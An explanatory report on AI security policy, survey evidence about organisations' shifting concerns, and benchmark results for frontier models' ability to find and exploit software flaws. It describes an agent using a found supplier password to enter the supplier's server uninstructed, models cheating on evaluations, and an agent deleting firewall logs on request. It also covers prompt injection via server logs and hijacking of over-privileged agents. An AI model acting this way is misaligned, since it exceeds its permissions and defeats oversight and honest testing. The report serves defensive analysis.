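# Securing AI and using AI for security: why concern has moved to cybersecurity risk, and what to do about it

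## What is the difference between securing AI and using AI for security?

Security of artificial intelligence (AI) means protecting AI models, their data and the systems built on them from attack, leakage and unauthorised use. AI for security means using AI to protect computer systems, for example by finding flaws, detecting intrusions or writing fixes. In an AI-enabled attack, attackers use AI to find targets, exploit flaws or deceive victims.

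Companies have used machine learning to filter spam and flag odd network traffic for decades. General-purpose language models that can read, write and run code are newer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its models had gone from completing a few lines of code to working on their own for hours or days.

### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not allow. Finding a vulnerability and writing a working exploit are separate tasks, and a person or a model may be good at only one. A publicly disclosed vulnerability usually receives a standard identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and the software's maker writes a patch, a change that removes the flaw. Users stay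 exposed until they install the patch. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers are already exploiting when it becomes public, so defenders have no time to prepare before the attacks begin.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model has published parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run and alter it outside the developer's control. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages, with limited human direction. An agent has tools, memory, data sources and permissions around its model, and an attacker can attack any of these.

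Dual use means that the same capability can serve legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's example is the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer preparing a patch or from someone planning a break-in. You can't tell which from the wording, because an attacker can also write "my code" about code they don't own.

### Secure, Defend and Thwart

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has given the three relations short names. Its Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes that an organisation's security programme should aim for, from knowing its legal duties to recovering after an attack. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, December 2025) considers what AI changes for each outcome under three headings.

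Secure corresponds to security of AI. It covers AI systems, their supply chains (including training data and machine-learning infrastructure), and the other systems and data they rely on. Defend corresponds to AI for security, which includes picking out real threats from large numbers of alerts, checking source code for flaws, suggesting what to do during an attack, and drafting incident reports. Thwart covers protection against AI-enabled attacks, such as deepfaked calls to employees, malware that AI rewrites to evade antivirus software, and agents that carry out several stages of a break-in.

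Thwart need not involve any AI on the defender's side. For identity checks, for instance, Megas and colleagues expect AI to make stolen credentials easier to get but see no change in the countermeasures. The outcome on permissions has different implications under Secure, Defend and Thwart. Under Secure, an organisation may need new policies for what its AI systems are allowed to do. Under Defend, it should periodically review the privileges of its defensive agents, and under Thwart it should keep its access controls strong enough to withstand automated attempts to obtain passwords and keys. In the draft, Megas and colleagues rate this outcome a high priority for Secure and Thwart and a moderate one for Defend, but they call such ratings subjective because they rest on expert judgement and observations from the field.

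Like NIST, the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) divides the subject into three parts: a larger attack surface, AI used by defenders and AI used by attackers.

The profile remains unfinished. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. The project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "SI" instead of "AI". The order, as printed in the Hindustan Times, does not require agencies to change historical documents, and the December draft keeps its old title. Only the vocabulary has changed. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that "superintelligence" ordinarily refers to a hypothetical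 intellect beyond human abilities, and that some agencies still write "AI".

### One agent in all three relations

A software company uses AI for security when, for example, it gives an AI agent its source code and server logs and asks it to find flaws. The agent might find that one page of the company's product never checks whether a visitor is allowed to see a customer's records. It could then search the logs for signs that anyone has exploited this and draft a patch for an engineer to review.

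The agent is also a target. It can read the company's unpublished code, any passwords left in that code, and its own list of flaws that nobody has fixed yet. An attacker might steal the digital keys it uses to log in to other systems, or tamper with an outside tool it uses. An attacker might also use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. Attackers can do this through server logs without first breaking into anything, because the logs record part of what each visitor sends and the agent reads them.

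Finally, an attacker could run much the same agent. If the company's product is open source, the attacker already has the code. If not, the attacker can study the program as sold. TechRound reports that OpenAI's tools for vetted defenders can analyse compiled software without the source code, and the same skill can be used for attack. The attacker's agent may find the same missing check, and the attacker can then ask it for an exploit instead of the patch the company's engineer would request.

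| Relation | Protects | Against | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI (Secure) | The agent, and the code, logs and accounts it can reach | Outsiders or insiders who try to hijack, mislead or copy it | Developer and vendor for design and testing; the company for permissions and monitoring |
| AI for security (Defend) | The company's product and its customers | Anyone who would exploit its flaws, with or without AI | The company's security team, which checks the findings and releases patches |
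| AI-enabled attack (Thwart) | The company, its staff and its customers | Attackers who run AI of their own | The company for its general defences; model developers for curbing misuse of the models they host |

The division of labour in the top row follows the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Its advice on design is mainly for developers, and its advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and the organisations that run agents. In the bottom row, a developer can do little about misuse after publishing a model's weights.

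One kind of failure doesn't fit the table well because it has no attacker. For example, the company's agent might find a supplier's password in the logs and use it to enter the supplier's server to confirm a suspected flaw, without anyone having hijacked the agent or asked it to do this. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), separates incidents in which AI is attacked from incidents in which the use or malfunction of AI causes the harm.

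In October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, named the case of the overstepping agent an "SI control incident", in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules or safeguards. According to the National Law Review, an action that results from prompt injection counts as instructed, since an adversary directed it. So if a planted log entry had sent the agent to the supplier's server, the company would have suffered an attack on its AI rather than a control incident. The supplier would be no better off, and many of the same precautions apply, such as minimal permissions and a short list of network addresses that the agent can contact. But after an injection the company has to find the planted text and whoever wrote it, while after a control incident it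 has to work out why the agent exceeded its task and whether similar agents have done the same.

NIST plans to divide its AI incident-response guidance the same way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and a possible second part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

### Why one organisation cannot manage them separately

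Megas and colleagues write that each focus area "enables the other two". Defensive AI works better when the organisation has secured it, and knowing how attackers use AI shows the organisation what to secure. Cuthill, who co-wrote the draft, said in NIST's announcement that every organisation will eventually have to deal with all three. The permissions that a defensive tool needs are a more pressing reason to address these areas together.

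An agent that can read only one file will miss many flaws, because vulnerabilities often arise where components meet, such as when one service trusts data that another failed to check. The agent needs access to most of the codebase to find these flaws. It may also need to run the program to tell a real flaw from a false alarm, and it needs the logs to learn whether anyone has exploited the flaw. These permissions make the agent a better defender, but anyone who takes control of the agent gets them too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore treat an agent's privileges as what determines how much risk it brings.

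They illustrate this with invented scenarios. In one, a company lets an agent handle purchasing and, to save trouble, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company reviews these permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, gains all of the agent's permissions, and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted account carried out each step. Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few privileges gets a program with many privileges to act on their behalf.

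Another scenario is closer to the code-reviewing agent. An agent that installs security patches has permission to write anywhere on the company's machines. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, which deletes the record of who has been probing the network. These scenarios are illustrations and don't show how often such failures happen, but a failure of this kind requires only an agent with excessive permissions and someone who makes such a request.

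The remedies come from ordinary security practice. Megas and colleagues advise giving each defensive agent its own identity and credentials, treating it as cautiously as a privileged human user, and granting only the permissions its role requires (the principle of least privilege). The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents should not be able to write to logs. Following this advice, the company in the example would give the agent a read-only copy of the code and a sealed test machine to run it on, and have an engineer approve every patch. Some exposure would remain because the agent's list of unfixed flaws is itself valuable to an attacker, so the company would have to protect the agent's output as well as its inputs.

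There is a tension in the official advice. The six agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the agent in the example, which reads unpublished source code for unknown flaws. Yet Megas and colleagues list detecting flaws in source code among the opportunities for defence, and suggest AI-assisted security testing as a way to keep pace with attackers who use AI. The agencies' recommendation of phased deployment, in which an agent gains access and autonomy gradually, partly resolves the tension, but a company must still decide whether to use the agent. Refusing it avoids creating a new target but leaves flaws in the product that someone else's agent could find.

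Dividing responsibility between departments can also leave the agent's risks unreviewed. If the security team buys the agent as a defensive product, and a separate AI committee reviews only chatbots and customer-facing tools, it's possible that nobody will ask what the agent could do in the wrong hands.

### Who may use a model, and what the model may reach

Securing AI and using AI for security both involve two decisions that people often confuse. The first is who may use a model, and for what. Usage restrictions bar people from using an AI system or bar a kind of use. For example, an employer might forbid staff to use chatbots, or a developer might offer its strongest hacking capabilities only to customers it has vetted. The second decision is what the system can read, which tools and accounts it can use, and where it can send information. Data and access controls set these limits.

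OpenAI uses its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began as a pilot in February 2026, to decide which users get stronger cyber capabilities, based on who they are and how far it trusts them. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company was adding tiers. Users in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on work such as vulnerability research. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommended that most defenders use the general model under Trusted Access. It kept a specialised version for work such as penetration testing, in which defenders attack a system with its owner's permission.

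Some of the confusion comes from the word "access". In the name of OpenAI's programme, it means a person's access to a model, but company security departments usually use it to mean what a person or running program can open. A customer can pass every check in OpenAI's programme and then give its agent the administrator password to a live customer database. An attacker who hijacks the agent still gets the database. Conversely, a company can run an open-weight model without any developer's vetting or approval, on a sealed machine that holds a copy of the company's code. Someone who hijacks that model gains little beyond the copy.

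Neither decision affects an attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, because no developer can withdraw the model and a company's controls on its agents apply only to those agents. The company has to rely on its general defences against that attacker: prompt patching, logins that require more than a password, and a network that limits how far an intruder can move.

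## What has changed in what stakeholders worry about?

In January 2026 the World Economic Forum reported that data leaks had become organisations' main concern about generative AI. In its annual survey, 34% of respondents named data leaks, up from 22% a year earlier. The share naming the "advancement of adversarial capabilities", meaning what AI adds to attackers' abilities, fell from 47% to 29%. The share of organisations that assess the security of their AI tools rose from 37% to 64%.

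A shift in concern towards security can mean three different things. The first is that companies now worry less about attackers using AI and more about what their own AI systems might leak. The second is that companies have stopped asking whether AI works and started asking whether it is safe to deploy. The third is that people who used to worry about powerful AI in general now worry about its hacking ability in particular. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

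The Forum published its results on 12 January 2026, so its respondents did not know about Claude Mythos Preview or the warnings that followed. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that model in April and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

### From attackers to a company's own data

The Forum's respondents included chief executives and chief information security officers (CISOs), who run a company's security department. Their organisations ranged in size from 1,000 employees or fewer to more than 100,000. The chart showing the reversal is titled "Top concerns related to genAI". The title and percentages suggest that each respondent could pick only one top concern. If so, a rise in one answer's share means a fall in another's. The share choosing adversarial capabilities fell by 18 percentage points, while the share choosing data leaks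 rose by 12 and the share choosing other concerns rose by six.

In a forced-choice question, someone can be as afraid of attackers as before and still rank data leaks first, for instance because their company has since connected a chatbot to its customer files. In the same survey, 87% of respondents called AI-related vulnerabilities the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025, and 77% reported an increase in online fraud and phishing, which does not suggest that they thought attackers had become less dangerous. The totals could also change without anyone changing their mind if the share of CISOs differed between the two years. The Forum found that CISOs worry most about ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's systems and demand payment, while chief executives are more concerned about fraud.

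In UK finance, at least, firms were worried about data before the Forum's reversal. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), firms rated the risks of their own AI use, and four of the top five concerned data: privacy and protection, quality, security, and bias.

In the largest survey since Mythos Preview, *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), the consulting firm PwC put its questions to 3,934 leaders in business and technology, spread over 71 countries, from May to July 2026. Among those who lead security, half named attacks on AI systems as one of the threats they were least prepared for. Cloud-related threats came next at 40%, followed by breaches at suppliers and other third parties at 34% and ransomware at 33%.

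PwC's result partly fits the Forum's finding, because security leaders see the company's own AI as a weak spot. But unlike an attack on an AI system, a data leak can happen without an attacker, such as when an employee pastes a contract into a public chatbot, so PwC's result doesn't show that concern has moved away from attackers. It also measures preparedness rather than worry. A company that has rehearsed for ransomware for years may fear it more than an attack on its AI and still be better prepared for it.

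PwC's figures are also hard to compare from year to year. Respondents to the previous edition, *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, ranked their top three threats, and the leading answers were cloud-related threats (33%), attacks on connected products (28%), third-party breaches (27%) and quantum computing (26%). The newer 50% counts everyone who put attacks on AI systems in their top five, according to Help Net Security's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders’ AI threat list*. People who can list five threats instead of three will name more, which could explain why cloud threats and third-party breaches each gained seven points. The order is a somewhat better guide than the percentages. Attacks on AI systems were not among the top four in the earlier edition and came first in the later one, though this would mean little if the earlier questionnaire did not offer that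 option.

PwC's figures on "AI-enabled attacks" don't measure how much companies fear attackers who use AI, because the category also includes attacks on AI. Within it, security and risk leaders felt least prepared for autonomous botnets (53%), adversarial attacks (52%) and data poisoning (52%). A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and one that AI directs would be an AI-enabled attack in the usual sense. The other two are attacks on AI. In an adversarial attack, someone subtly alters an AI system's input to make it answer wrongly, and in data poisoning, someone adds misleading records to the data a model learns from.

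The answers on spending separate the two concerns better. When PwC asked what was influencing cyber budgets for the coming year, 51% of respondents named data protection and trust, 46% named defence against AI-enabled attacks, and 45% named securing AI and autonomous agents. These shares add up to 142%, so respondents could name more than one. Companies appear to have added a concern about their own systems and data to the one they already had about attackers.

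PwC has a commercial interest in these results because it sells security advice and managed services, meaning that it runs part of a client's security for a fee. It concludes from the survey that managed services "have become essential". This is no reason to think the numbers are false, but asking companies what they are least prepared for will always produce a list of gaps that PwC offers to fill.

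### From whether AI works to whether it is safe to deploy

KPMG, another consulting firm that sells security services, surveyed 1,400 chief executives. iProfesional's *Los CEO priorizan la ciberseguridad pero reconocen riesgos geopolíticos y más regulaciones* reports that the survey ran from 11 August to 21 September 2026 and covered only companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. People Matters' *31% flag cyber risks, 28% cite economic uncertainty* reports that 57% of the chief executives named ethical concerns as a challenge in putting AI to use, 52% named cybersecurity and 51% named cost.

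Ethics and cybersecurity overlap in this list. KPMG's ethical concerns include privacy, bias, accountability and transparency, so a chief executive who fears that an AI assistant will expose customer records could choose either answer. The five-point gap is therefore weak evidence of which problem executives take more seriously. The one-point gap between cybersecurity and cost is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

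The two leading answers suggest that executives care about safe deployment at least as much as about cost. This is probably not new. Business Chief's *KPMG's Global CEO Outlook* reports that in KPMG's 2025 survey, 59% cited ethical concerns, which also led in 2026, 52% cited data readiness and 50% cited a lack of regulation. Data readiness means whether a company's data is in good enough shape for AI to use, so it is the closest of the three to a concern about whether AI will work. The two lists could be read as cybersecurity replacing it, although the wording seems to have changed between the years. For example, "lack of regulation" in 2025 has no clear counterpart in 2026, when 41% cited differences in rules between countries.

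The trend is clearer in another KPMG question, which asked chief executives about the main threats to their company's growth. In 2026, 31% named cybersecurity and data security. 聯合新聞網's *KPMG全球發布全球CEO前瞻大調查 資安風險躍居首位* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese news site, gives the 2025 figure as 23% and says that the risk rose from third place to first. If the two samples were similar, chance alone would rarely produce an eight-point rise. But the question was not about AI, and chief executives could have been thinking of hacks that didn't involve it. iProfesional connects the result with several very large hacks in the preceding months.

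How companies handle their AI tools is better evidence of their concerns than the obstacles they name. In the World Economic Forum's survey, the share of organisations with a process for checking whether an AI tool is secure before they deploy it rose from 37% to 64%. That 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that check only once. About a third have no process at all. The Forum also found that 71% of organisations that consider themselves highly resilient review their AI tools regularly, against 20% of those that consider themselves insufficiently resilient. The same people judged their organisation's resilience and reported its reviews, so some of that difference may come from a tendency to describe one's own organisation favourably.

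British financial firms show the same preference for checks before launch. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) surveyed 196 of them for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey in the series. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards. Human approval, review before deployment and checks on suppliers were common, but continued monitoring and tests for data leakage were much less common.

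Companies also haven't settled whether AI works. More than half of PwC's respondents still ranked the technology's reliability and maturity among the top three barriers to giving security agents more autonomy. Companies are adopting AI anyway. In the UK surveys, the share of financial firms using it rose from 58% in 2022 to 75% in 2024 and 86% in 2026. Firms seem to be handling their remaining doubts by limiting autonomy. In 2026, 80% had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy. Safety has become a more pressing concern because more AI is in use, and it is still unclear whether AI works for the tasks where a mistake would do the most harm.

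### From general capability to hacking

The Bank of England's assessments offer the strongest evidence that concern has moved towards hacking. In the first quarter of 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the UK financial system as a whole, highlighted two uses of more autonomous AI, payments and trading. It asked, for example, who is liable when an agent makes a disputed payment, and whether many AI trading systems might react to news in the same way at once. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, called cyber risk the "most immediate concern" from frontier AI. The report still listed payments and trading, but described such channels as less immediate and in some cases more speculative.

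Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were released between these assessments. In May the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury responded with a warning to financial firms, *The Bank, FCA and HM Treasury joint statement on Frontier AI models*. They said the cyber capabilities of current models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. They told boards to learn enough about the risk to set a direction, and firms to prepare to fix more flaws, faster. The FCA noted that the statement brought together existing messages and introduced no new expectations.

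In its July report, the committee described two ways better hacking models could disrupt finance. Attackers could use them to find and exploit flaws at greater scale and across several stages of a break-in. Firms could also cause disruption themselves, because having to install patches more quickly and more often makes them more likely to break something. The Bank of England therefore wanted its tests to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through shared technology suppliers. It also asked whether critical systems need stronger means of recovery, such as a stand-in facility that could maintain a minimum level of service.

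Hacking ability overlaps with general capability. In the Bank of England's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Governor Andrew Bailey attributes a step change in GPT-5.5's cyber capability to the model's progress on long and complex software tasks. A model that can write code, use tools and recover from its own errors can also find and exploit flaws. The Bank turned its attention to hacking because it was the first serious risk to banks that general progress produced. In July the committee wrote that frontier AI might bring other step changes.

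The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November widened the concern again. In July the main fear had been of people who use AI to attack, but by November the committee was also worried about control incidents, in which agents exceed their instructions. It wrote that AI agents and open-weight models had become more sophisticated, and that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control single agents and groups of agents. It said these developments were making cyber and operational risks "a more prominent threat to financial stability". The committee mentioned open-weight models because, as the Chinese-language newspaper report *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫* (世界新聞網) summarises it, they can cost less to run than proprietary ones, and users can more easily disable or remove their safeguards.

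The Bank and the firms it supervises were already worried about hacking. Twice a year the Bank asks firms which risks to the UK financial system concern them most. It gives them a list of examples that includes cyberattack, but they can answer in their own words (Bank of England, 2025). This avoids the forced choice that makes the Forum's figures hard to interpret, though the samples are small. Cyberattack was one of the two most cited risks in the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2025), which covers 59 firms in July and August 2025. It was again in the top two, alongside geopolitical risk, in the Bank of England's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026), which covers 57 firms that answered in January and February, before Mythos Preview. Bailey called the risk "already prominent" in a November speech, as LBC's *Overvaluing AI stocks may cause ‘bubble’ to burst, warns Bank of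 England* reports. UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, similarly took the July report to mean that cyber risk is old but frontier AI could change its speed, scale and economics.

In the 2024 survey of AI use, firms already rated cybersecurity as the highest systemic risk from AI. Lewis Silkin reports that in 2026 they rated the amplification of cyber risk and dependence on critical third parties as the most significant systemic risks, and 80% expected frontier models' cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk profile within two years. That 80% combines "moderate" and "high" answers, which mean rather different things, and the firms were replying to their own supervisors, who had warned them about this risk that year. The top of the ranking changed little between the two surveys, but firms' expectation that a specific kind of model will affect them within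 a specific time is new.

The Bank, too, still worries about AI risks other than cyber risk. The committee's November summary first discusses energy prices, government debt and swings in investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, by Milliken and Seers, reports that the large companies building AI data centres were on course to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*, a record number of participants in the systemic risk survey of September 2026 cited risks around AI. Given these other worries, some of them may have meant a fall in AI share prices rather than hacking.

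### How the groups differ

The evidence for each claim depends heavily on whose views one looks at.

| Group | From attackers to own data | From whether AI works to whether it is safe | From general capability to hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Some support, from a survey that mixes them with security staff | Safety ranks high, but ethics already led in 2025 | Cyber risk in general has risen; little evidence about AI in particular |
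| Security staff | They worry about attacks on their AI as well as attacks by AI | More checks before deployment; doubts about reliability remain | Little direct evidence of a trend |
| Regulators (UK finance) | They worry about both | They ask for secure deployment, not for firms to stop using AI | Strong support, between early 2026 and July |
| Developers | No survey evidence | No survey evidence | Some support, from how they release models |

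Executives were growing more worried about cyber risk before Mythos Preview. In January 2026, PwC (2026) reported that the 4,454 chief executives in its annual survey, from 95 countries and territories, had become more worried about cyber risk, but also about economic volatility and geopolitical conflict. So the later rise in KPMG's figures may continue a trend that began for reasons other than new AI models. The worry has not made executives less keen to invest in AI. In KPMG's survey, the share who call AI a top investment priority rose from 71% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, while 45% said they had increased spending on cybersecurity and digital resilience.

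Security staff look further into technical detail than executives do, so their priorities differ. In PwC's survey, quantum computing, which could one day break common forms of encryption, ranked seventh among the threats organisations felt least prepared for, but CISOs ranked it fourth. A separate KPMG survey of US security leaders ranks generative and agentic AI first among emerging technologies for threat impact, ahead of connected devices and cloud computing. "Threat impact" could refer to attackers' use of AI or to weaknesses in a company's own agents, so the ranking doesn't show which of these the security leaders had in mind.

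Security staff, who know most about attacks, also do not appear to have final responsibility for AI in most companies. When PwC asked chief executives and security and risk leaders who is accountable for AI governance and risk, only 17% named the CISO or the security function, while 29% named the technology function and 26% a dedicated AI leader or team. (Help Net Security gives the share with dedicated AI roles as a third; the 26% is PwC's own figure.)

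The regulatory evidence comes almost entirely from British finance, where supervisors publish their reasoning several times a year. A regulator responsible for hospitals or schools might rank the risks differently. The British authorities also worry about data exposure, including when firms use AI for security. On 2 September 2026, the FCA published a review of how firms use frontier models for cyber defence, and the Bank published an article on the harness, meaning the tools, data and controls around a model. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* says one of the main difficulties is deciding how much of the organisation's information to give the model and its harness.

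None of these surveys reports AI developers' views separately, so their concerns have to be inferred from how they release models. OpenAI began vetting users for access to stronger cyber capabilities in February 2026, three months before the UK authorities issued their joint statement, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. Both companies singled out hacking and left most other uses of their models open, which suggests that this capability in particular worried them. But release decisions are imperfect evidence of worry, because calling a model too dangerous for general release also advertises its capability, and developers can sell access to vetted defenders.

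## How well can frontier models find and exploit software flaws?

The strongest models of autumn 2026 can find previously unknown flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for some of them without human guidance. It is less clear how well they would do against an organisation that is watching for intruders, because most tests don't include defenders.

### Kinds of test

Capture-the-flag exercises test one hacking skill at a time. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable system, and the model has to use the weakness to retrieve it. Scoring is simple, but the exercise guarantees that a weakness exists, while a real attacker often can't be sure of that. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes two further problems in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI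 Frameworks* (2026). Developers give their models different hacking tools, so one company's scores are hard to compare with another's. Solutions to some exercises are also public, so they may have been in a model's training data.

Exploit-building tests start from a known flaw. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. A program then checks which of 16 capabilities the model's exploit achieves, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses. Because the patch shows the model where the flaw is, the score doesn't measure whether the model could have found it. ExploitGym covers almost 900 flaws in a wider range of software, including the core of the Linux operating system, and gives no credit for partial progress.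 In its basic setting, the testers switch off some standard protections.

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to link many steps into a complete attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones. Its 32 steps run from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish them. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the range has no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The model also starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it could get in.

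Some testers use real, current software with no planted flaw. This comes closest to what an attacker faces, but a model's success depends on how secure the chosen products are. The Frontier Model Forum also describes controlled trials, which compare people who have AI help with people who have only other tools, such as search engines. Only these trials measure how much a model adds to what a novice could do without it, rather than just what the model can do.

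All the automated tests can understate or overstate a model's hacking ability. They limit how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model can read and write, and a low limit can hide what it could do with more. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens. Models can also cheat, which can raise their scores without any hacking skill. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

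### The results for Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag exercises. No model could solve any exercise at that level before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck on the part with ordinary office computers, so the failure doesn't show that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

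The first results were soon out of date. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The research group Epoch AI says in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Anthropic's selected partners received this newer version. The better-known earlier result on The Last Ones, 3 in 10, therefore understates what those partners could use.

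OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later post. The difference hardly matters, because ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Even a model that succeeds half the time on average would complete three or fewer of its ten attempts in about one test out of six.

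The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, ran larger tests. The table shows scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult capture-the-flag exercises.

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | CTF-Archive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21.4 | 39.3 |

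Mythos Preview is clearly ahead at building exploits, where the margins of error are about one point. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on the capture-the-flag exercises, but the margins there are nearly three points for each model, so the two could be equally good. CAISI tested the three closed models with the developers' external filters switched off, so ordinary users of the public versions would get more refusals.

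An ExploitBench score of 57.2 means that the model achieved 57.2% of all the intermediate and final capabilities, not that 57.2% of its exploits worked. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview completed exploits for 21 of the 41 flaws, reaching the top level, where it could run code of its choice. No other model tested reached that level in the standard set-up. Mythos Preview's lead was therefore larger for complete exploits than the scores suggest. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

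ExploitGym shows a similar gap between generations. Within two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built a working exploit for 157 of the flaws and Opus 4.6 for 15, counting only exploits that used the intended flaw. Including successes that used a different flaw raises the totals to 226 and 36. These higher figures may be the better guide to risk, since an attacker can use whichever flaw works.

### The models of autumn 2026

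OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench. This score isn't comparable with CAISI's 57.2 for Mythos Preview, because OpenAI pools five attempts at each flaw and gives full marks if any attempt reaches the top level.

OpenAI thinks the score may be too high because the flaws date from 2023 onwards and Astra's training data may have included descriptions of them. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded far more often on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws.

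OpenAI's security experts then set Astra to work on a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not give it ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on the browser, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control in less than 12 hours. It could run up to 64 helper agents at once, more than most standard tests allow, so the results are closer to what a well-funded attacker might get.

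Irregular, a security company that tests models for several developers, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, and Astra had no success against fully hardened targets, meaning systems with all their protections in place. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate, since Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges and only 30% of the "medium" ones.

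Irregular and OpenAI seem to disagree about how well Astra can attack hardened targets. OpenAI reports a complete attack on the official release of a hardened browser, but in Irregular's browser example the testers had switched off a protection that a real attacker would have to get past. The companies may have given Astra different amounts of time and computing power, or meant different things by "hardened". One well-resourced success shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often Astra would succeed.

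Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading defences, succeeding in 52% of attempts compared with 51%, while both approached or reached 100% in simulated network attacks. Ranges such as The Last Ones don't penalise an attacker for being noticed, so progress on them probably overstates progress against organisations that monitor their networks.

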